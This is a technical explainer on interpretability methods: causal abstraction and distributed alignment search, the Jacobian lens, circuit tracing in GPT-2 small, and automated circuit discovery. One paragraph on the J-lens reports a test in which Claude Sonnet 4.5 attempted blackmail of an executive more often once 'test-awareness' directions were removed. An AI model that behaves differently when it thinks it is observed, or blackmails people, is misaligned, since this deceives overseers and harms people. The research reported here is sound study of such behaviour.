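One of their tasks gives the network four objects and asks whether two comparisons agree. The causal model has a variable $P$ for whether the first two objects match, a variable $Q$ for whether the last two match, and an output that is "yes" if $P$ and $Q$ have the same value. Here is a swap of $P$ between two inputs:

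| Run | $P$ | $Q$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base input: A, A, B, C | true | false | no |
| Source input: D, E, F, F | false | true | no |
| Base input with $P$ from the source | false | false | yes |

This is a good test because both inputs have the answer "no", but the causal model predicts "yes" after the swap. Copying the source's answer into the base run wouldn't produce a "yes".

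To make the same swap in the network, the researcher has to find where it keeps $P$, which may not be in any single neuron. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations and assigns the first $k$ rotated coordinates to $P$. If $R_k$ contains the first $k$ rows of the rotation matrix, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the swapped activation is

$$h^* = h_b + R_k^{\top} R_k\,(h_s - h_b).$$

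Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the causal model's predictions. The researcher then tries new pairs of inputs and measures how often the outputs match the predictions, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. Chance alone could give 50% when the answers are evenly split between yes and no. Geiger and colleagues reached close to perfect scores on this task in small networks. Rotating the axes by 45° also separates the two concepts in the earlier cat-and-car example.

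The formal idea behind the test is causal abstraction. Let $N_i(x)$ be all the network's activations on input $x$ under an intervention $i$, and let $\tau$ translate those activations into values of the causal model's variables. Let $C_{\omega(i)}(x)$ be the values in the causal model under the matching intervention $\omega(i)$. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = C_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

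for every input and every intervention we allow. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or intervene directly on the causal model. Interchange intervention accuracy checks only a sample of these cases, and usually only the outputs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They asked it whether a price fell between two limits. The causal models that fitted well checked the price against each limit separately and combined the two results. Alternatives, such as measuring the distance to the midpoint of the range, fitted less well. A probe could not have shown this, since it might well find the midpoint distance whether or not Alpaca used it.

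### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a swap can succeed even when it is made in the wrong place. Take a network that receives a number $x$, has hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also equals $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

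With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) moves the base activation by (2, 2, 0), to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output. Swapping either the first or the second unit alone does not change the output. The combined swap works because it uses variation in the first unit, which does not affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive but does affect the output. A researcher who saw only the matching output might mistakenly conclude that the network stores $x$ along this direction.

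Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP layer changed the answer, but most of this change vanished after they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights cancel out.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including several developers of distributed alignment search, argued that even intuitively good explanations could count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions.

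The disagreement partly depends on what the researcher claims. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0) controls the output, but the network doesn't normally pass $x$ to the output that way. A researcher who only wants to control the output can stop at the first finding, but one who wants to know the mechanism needs to check that activations along the direction vary on ordinary inputs and that later weights read the part that varies.

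A more general objection concerns how flexible the translation $\tau$ is allowed to be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) considered arbitrary nonlinear maps instead of rotations and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such maps can align any network with any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the two-name task with language models that had random weights. Those models couldn't do the task, so the map had supplied the computation.

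A rotation is much less able to do this, so a high score is more informative. But allowing only rotations assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and the score can't justify that assumption. Running the same search on a randomly initialised network is a sensible control. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score reflects the map rather than anything the network learned in training.

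### Separating what a model can put into words

All these methods need the researcher to supply a concept or a causal model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used the model's vocabulary as the list of concepts instead. This roughly divided activation space into what the model is ready to put into words and everything else.

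Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

They average over positions and 1,000 prompts, so effects specific to one context mostly cancel out. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding gives each token a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. A simpler tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same structure, but less reliably in earlier layers.

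There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions may together span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" by sparsity, as the set of points that are sums of a few token directions, typically at most 25, with no negative coefficients. It has no neurons or linear subspace of its own. They split each activation into the nearest such point and a remainder. The J-space part never explained more than about 10% of the variance in activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, the J-space held coherent content from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

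To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" without writing it. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. *J-Space* (2026), a community explainer, applied the lens to a similar prompt in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, and found "spiders" as the top word in layers 22 to 24.

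The same swap should work for any question about the concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent as expected. But across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The failures were concentrated where the original word was weak in the readout.

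Gurnee and colleagues also tested ordinary concept directions. They built a probe for each hidden step by taking the average activation over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all the hidden steps. They split each probe into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped the two parts separately on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
| --- | --- |
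| The raw token directions | 60% |
| The probe's J-space part (about 10–15% of its variance) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

So a small part of the difference-of-means direction produced most of its effect on this kind of reasoning. The rest may still matter for other tasks. For example, the researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced this representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens for both tasks, so, as with probes, the concept was readable even where this representation of it didn't affect the output.

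Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position barely reduced performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text. Performance on reasoning with a hidden step fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, dropped well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic oversimplifies when it says in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts.

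Anthropic invited outside reviews, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda, one of the reviewers, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives a rough view of it. When his team tried to reproduce the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

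On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer in Qwen worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This leaves open the simpler explanation that the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so swapping one partly swaps the other. Results from Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against this, because swaps of the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer.

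Nanda is also wary of experiments that let the model write at length. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Removing the directions may have removed a belief that the situation was fake. Or it may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which could also change its behavior, because what a model has already written affects what it does next.

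Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in the same commentary, accept that some representations have a privileged role but question whether they form one connected system. The lens selects directions by their effect on future words, so these directions could be unusually influential for many separate reasons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is also limited by its single-token vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers also haven't yet found the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space.

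## Tracing one behaviour to a circuit

A researcher who starts from a behaviour wants to know which units produce it and what they pass to each other. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it.
2. Write "clean" prompts that bring out the behaviour, and matching "corrupted" prompts that lack whatever the behaviour depends on.
3. Copy activations from one run into the other, one unit at a time, and see which copies move the number.
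4. Find out which later units read from the units that matter.
5. Remove the connections that make little difference.
6. Work out what each remaining unit does.
7. Test whether the remaining circuit behaves like the whole model.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still test new methods on this task.

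### Choosing the number and the prompts

Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name beat the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigned probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored the same model on its predicted next token and reported 79.7% accuracy. The logit difference is a good measure of how the model chooses between two names, but it doesn't measure what leads the model to produce a name at all.

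It is worth checking that the metric tracks the behaviour being studied. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's answer towards it. The researchers measured the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer matching the anchor, and confirmed that it tracked anchoring in the model's behaviour before they looked for a circuit.

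The corrupted prompts matter just as much. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". A name should still come next, but no name repeats, so nothing in the prompt indicates which one. A unit that only signals that a name comes next has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching will not find it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

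### The patching score

Activation patching measures how much of the behaviour comes back when we copy one clean activation into the corrupted run:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on a corrupted prompt that swaps the roles of the two names. We rerun the corrupted prompt with one head's activation from the clean run, and the difference rises to 2.5. Restoring this one activation has recovered (2.5 + 1.0)/(4.0 + 1.0) = 70% of the gap. The percentages for several heads can add up to far more than 100%, so 70% is not the head's share of the computation.

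We can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results. In the earlier example of a backup pair, restoring either unit fully recovers the behaviour, while corrupting either one leaves it intact. In the chain, restoring one unit recovers none of the behaviour, while corrupting one destroys it. A researcher who tries only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

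### Following the paths between units

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. If head A adds 1 point to the logit difference directly and another 2 points through head B, patching A shows a total effect of 3 but not how much of it passes through B.

Wang and colleagues separated the routes with path patching. To test the path from A to B, they ran the clean prompt with A's activation from the corrupted prompt, held every other head at its clean value, and recorded B's input. They then ran the clean prompt again, replacing only B's input with the recorded one and letting everything after B respond normally. In our example, the path from A to B gets 2 points and the direct path from A to the output gets 1.

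They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out most of a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Below, head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

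| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token (2) | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token (3) | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction (4) | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and give a similar signal |
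| S-inhibition (4) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, read that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover (3) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover (2) | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (8) | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

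The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John.

Path patching shows that a head matters, but not what it does. The three name movers gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's output and value matrices and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

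The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name was repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of information by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Position had the larger effect. Reversing only the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name received the higher logit. Reversing only the identity information lowered it to 1.77.

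The induction heads would have been easy to misread, because such heads help continue repeated text in the induction circuit described earlier. Here their output mainly gives the S-inhibition heads the position where the repeated name first occurred. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads do this. They also don't know why the negative name movers exist, but suggest that these heads may reduce the model's loss on mistakes by making its predictions less confident.

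The account also leaves out the MLPs, even though the 26 heads don't perform the task alone. The MLPs stayed active in every test of the circuit. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average logit difference, and let $F(C)$ be the circuit's, measured with the output of every head outside the circuit replaced by its average over the three-name prompts. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests.

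Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.

The 26-head circuit's result is less convincing when compared with that of a cruder 13-head circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and some other heads. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was more faithful with half as many heads.

Completeness is a stricter test, designed to catch such omissions. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ should have the same effect on the circuit as on the model:

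$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \approx 0.$$

If we remove the three name movers from the 13-head circuit, none of its remaining heads can copy the name. In the whole model, other heads take over copying the name, so the gap between the circuit and the model is large. For the 26-head circuit, the gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's score. These gaps show that the circuit is incomplete, but the sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so nobody had identified how.

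Minimality guards against padding. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that $v$ makes a clear difference once $K$ is gone:

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big| > 0.$$

The set $K$ is necessary because similar heads can hide each other's effects. For instance, with the other three induction heads removed, the circuit scored 2.12 with head 5.5 and 0.97 without it. Every head passed, but some only just. The weakest backup heads changed the score by about 1% of the model's total, a very low threshold for passing.

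Later work often measures faithfulness from a different zero point. Mueller and colleagues use

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with everything ablated. In our earlier example, a circuit scoring 2.5 would get 70% by this formula. Dividing 2.5 by the clean score of 4.0, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 62.5%. Percentages from different papers aren't directly comparable.

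### Automating the search

Step 5 is tedious to do by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which automates it. The researcher chooses the units, the task and a threshold. ACDC then works backwards from the output through the connections, or edges. It replaces the value each edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the measured effect is below the threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit, but the researcher still has to work out what its units do.

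ACDC tests each edge by running the model, so it picks up effects that only appear after earlier deletions. But it's slow, because GPT-2 small has around 10,000 edges and each needs a forward pass. It can also miss one of two edges that back each other up. The first one tested looks useless and gets deleted, and the second then looks essential and stays. Which edge ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of testing.

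Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges, which gives edge attribution patching, or EAP. If an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of patching it is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

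Two forward passes and one backward pass give these scores for every edge at once. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, and it can be badly wrong when it isn't. Suppose the logit difference equals an activation $a$ up to 2 and stays at 2 above that, and that $a$ is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

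EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. At $a$ = 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives −1, the correct answer. EAP-IG needs a few more passes, typically five steps instead of one.

The choice of metric can also make EAP fail. ACDC's developers recommended KL divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's output probabilities. It is zero before any patching and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used logit differences and similar measures instead.

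Syed and colleagues also found that EAP estimated the true patching effects poorly, explaining only 27% of their variance in a small model that completes Python documentation. Even so, EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand, because it only has to rank the edges roughly correctly. The researchers recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains.

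Matching a known circuit is weak evidence that a new one is faithful, though. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) grew an EAP circuit for the name task until it contained at least 90% of the units that Wang and colleagues had found, but its faithfulness was 0%. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuit overlapped heavily with the one from exact patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP.

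### Which method does best

Mueller and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks and several models. They built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averaged the distance between each circuit's faithfulness and 1. Zero is perfect. Here are some results for the name task:

| Method | Cost | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | None | 0.75 | 0.72 |
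| Exact patching of each edge | One forward pass per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | Two forward passes, one backward | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | A few times the cost of EAP | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learned mask | Training, with high memory use | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | About the same as EAP | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The learned mask gives each edge an adjustable weight and trains the weights to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible. Whole units score poorly partly because the scoring counts each unit as all of its outgoing edges.

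EAP-IG had the best average across tasks. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse on Qwen than an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain this. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, and the effects of single edges don't reliably predict what happens when thousands are removed at once.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes EAP-IG as generally the strongest automated method on this benchmark, but the benchmark's average gives little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest for people to read. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 2% of the edges and everything with more would still score about 0.02.

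*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer, also works well for edges between large units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared relevance patching with EAP-IG across six tasks and five models, but found that only 23% of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either method's circuit for a task appeared in both.

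EAP-IG is a sensible first method to try on a large model, but its circuit needs checking with a second method, for example by running ACDC on the edges that EAP-IG keeps. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes both so that users can check one against the other.

### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers to check for similar heads they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Several heads that had written little towards the right name had become the main contributors, and one negative name mover had begun to help.

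This is called self-repair. As with the backup pair described earlier, a simple ablation makes the name movers look almost irrelevant. Path patching to the logits is less vulnerable because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate. If a head has a large direct effect but removing it has only a small effect, that is a sign of self-repair. Removing the suspected group together and then repeating the path patching shows which heads take over.

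Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers even when the network is intact, two attend equally to both names, and two mostly follow the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup effect comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

### Scores that depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit, changing one detail of the method at a time. The original 87% came from ablating whole heads with average values at particular token positions. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they still kept to particular token positions. Using activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages gave lower scores, as did ablating at every position.

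The percentage recovered even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 1.75/2.5 = 70%. Averaging the two ratios, 50% and 150%, gives 100%. Ratios also become very large when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

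Some of these differences arise because the ablation methods test different things. Zero ablation also removes the constant signal that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies that signal. Replacing activations with averages from the three-name prompts leaves the signal in place. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric. They do recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, which Wang and colleagues hadn't done. No two of the seven earlier papers they surveyed had used exactly the same method.

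### Circuits that fit only some prompts

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates. To test whether their explanation predicted anything new, they added a sentence that repeats the name the model should predict. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so detecting repetition shouldn't help much. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't responsible.

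The prediction was right, but something outside the proposed procedure must also help the model choose the right name. The procedure discards every repeated name, which would leave nothing to output, yet the model still scored the right name higher on about 77% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, but did not explain why.

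The fit is uneven even within the original templates. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness was higher when the subject came first in the opening clause than when it came second, and that it varied widely between individual prompts. Faithfulness can average near 100% even when the circuit overshoots on some prompts and fails on others. It's better to report the spread and the worst cases too, and to test on templates that weren't used to find the circuit.

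To measure how much circuits vary within a task, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. When the units were heads and MLPs, a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With single neurons, the median was 4%. The high overlap among heads and MLPs may have little to do with the task itself, because many of them also appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks.

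## When one attention head or layer takes part in several tasks

A head can appear in the circuits for two tasks for at least three reasons. It may perform one operation that both tasks need, such as finding where a word occurred before. It may perform two unrelated operations, one for each task. Or it may do something that nearly every task needs, such as turning raw tokens into a form that later layers can read. We can't distinguish these cases by counting the heads that the two circuits share. Removing the head doesn't help much either, because both tasks get worse in all three cases.

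Why a head takes part in two tasks determines whether a description of it from one task applies to the other. If the head performs the same operation in both, the description should hold. If it performs two different operations, the description leaves one out. If the head does general-purpose processing, the description may be accurate but explain little about how the model does either task.

| What the shared head does | Evidence for it |
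| --- | --- |
| One operation that both tasks use | One rule for where the head attends and what it copies fits both tasks, and changing the head has the effect that the other task's circuit predicts |
| Several unrelated operations | The head's activations fall into separate groups, and removing part of the head harms only one task |
| General machinery | Removing the head also harms tasks that have nothing in common with these two |

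### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known example of one operation with many uses. It is the second head in the induction circuit described earlier, and it raises the score of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Its query, which represents "the current token is A", matches a key that represents "the previous token was A". This works for any token A, so the same head can help with names, code or a repeated phrase.

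An induction head can match words that are similar rather than identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool from Anthropic for inspecting attention heads, describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that continued repeated words but also responded to rhymes. In one poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The largest contribution came from matching the vowel sound at the end of the current line with a line break after a similar sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy a word, but its matching rule was looser. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

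### Two tasks in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model reuses a whole circuit across tasks. They first found that GPT-2 medium chooses between two names in much the same way as GPT-2 small. They then gave GPT-2 medium a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. They used path patching to trace how the model does each task and compared the top 2% of heads at each stage.

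The two circuits contained 32 heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. In each task, some heads detect that a word has occurred twice, and mover heads copy the answer to the output. The circuits differ between these two steps. In the names task, three inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers its score. In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads send the mover heads information about which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

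Without intervention, GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours in the colour task but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike, so their signal didn't help the model choose. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model still answered correctly every example it had got right before.

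The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers made heads that suppress answers attend to the wrong ones. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by lowering the scores of the wrong colours. The inhibition heads provide better evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and their direct effect on the output was too small to explain this. The rise came through the mover heads, which attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the output scores, as expected from the circuit for names. So a connection between heads worked the same way in both tasks, which counting shared heads could not have shown.

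Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap much. Merullo and colleagues point out that the known circuit for a "greater than" task in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

### Six tasks in five models

The results change when researchers count MLP blocks as well as heads and compare tasks that have little in common. Li and Subramani tested two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B, on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

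For each prompt $i$ they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores, $C_i$. A task's circuit $S$ contains the units that appeared for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They measured consistency as the average share of each prompt's units that belong to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

This is the measure behind the medians given earlier, 89% for heads and MLP blocks and 4% for single neurons.

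To measure specificity, they set a circuit's outputs to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, then the specificity gap for A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

As an invented example, suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and that removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 50, 55, 60, 65 and 65 points. The average for the other five is 59, so the gap is 1 point, and the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition.

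The real results for heads and MLP blocks were similar. The average gap was 0.7 points for circuits from EAP-IG and 5.4 points for those from relevance patching. With single neurons as the units, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

Part of the explanation is that the circuits contain a large share of each model's MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The model has 28 MLP blocks, so removing any task's circuit removed at least half of them, and it would be surprising if unrelated tasks survived. In Gemma 2 2B, each circuit had about 24 units, of which roughly 19 to 24 were MLP blocks. That model has 26 MLP blocks, so overlap between circuits was almost unavoidable.

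The EAP-IG gap was still only 1.6 points when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages over the corrupted prompts instead of with zeros, so zero ablation doesn't explain the small gap. The averages preserve whatever is constant across a task's prompts, so the shared units probably also carry information that varies from one prompt to the next.

They also split each pair of circuits into the units they shared and the units found in only one. For every task except addition, removing the shared units did the most damage, and removing the unshared units tended to hurt other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. Removing the units found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25% on average.

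The other three shared units in Llama-3.2-3B were attention heads, and they did different things:

- Head 4.10 gave 76% of its attention to the start-of-text token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, because heads attend to it when they have nothing useful to copy.
- Head 15.18 gave 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It favoured digits in addition, "true" and "false" in Boolean logic and names in the name task.
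- Head 9.21 divided its attention between the start and the body, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

Head 15.18 may perform one operation, which is to read the items the task is about, wherever they occur. But its attention pattern doesn't show what it does with those items, and nobody has yet analysed the 14 MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani discuss two possible explanations for the overlap. It may reflect a limit of the method, because two tasks may use different features inside the same MLP block, and any method that treats the block as a single unit will count it as shared. Alternatively, the network may actually reuse the same operations across tasks because training favours operations that many tasks can use. This would help to explain why models generalise, and would make the shared core worth studying for its own sake.

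There is good evidence that the method is at least partly responsible. The tasks separate much better at the level of neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, compared with the earlier figure of 23% for EAP-IG and relevance patching on the same task, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. But this doesn't rule out real reuse, which Merullo and colleagues supported with an intervention as well as a count. Li and Subramani also studied only models of up to 4 billion parameters, on tasks with short answers.

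### Several operations in one head

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, describes a polysemantic head that Janiak and colleagues studied in 2023 in a four-layer model. Depending on the context, the head attended to the last few tokens, acted as an induction head, or attended from an indented line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation. The researchers wrote prompts for each behaviour and forced the head to attend only to the start-of-text token at the position where the behaviour occurred. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 25% on the induction prompts, from 100% to 4% on the indentation prompts and from 100% to 80% on the recent-token prompts.

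*Successor Heads* (2023) describes an attention head that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and also helps complete acronyms.

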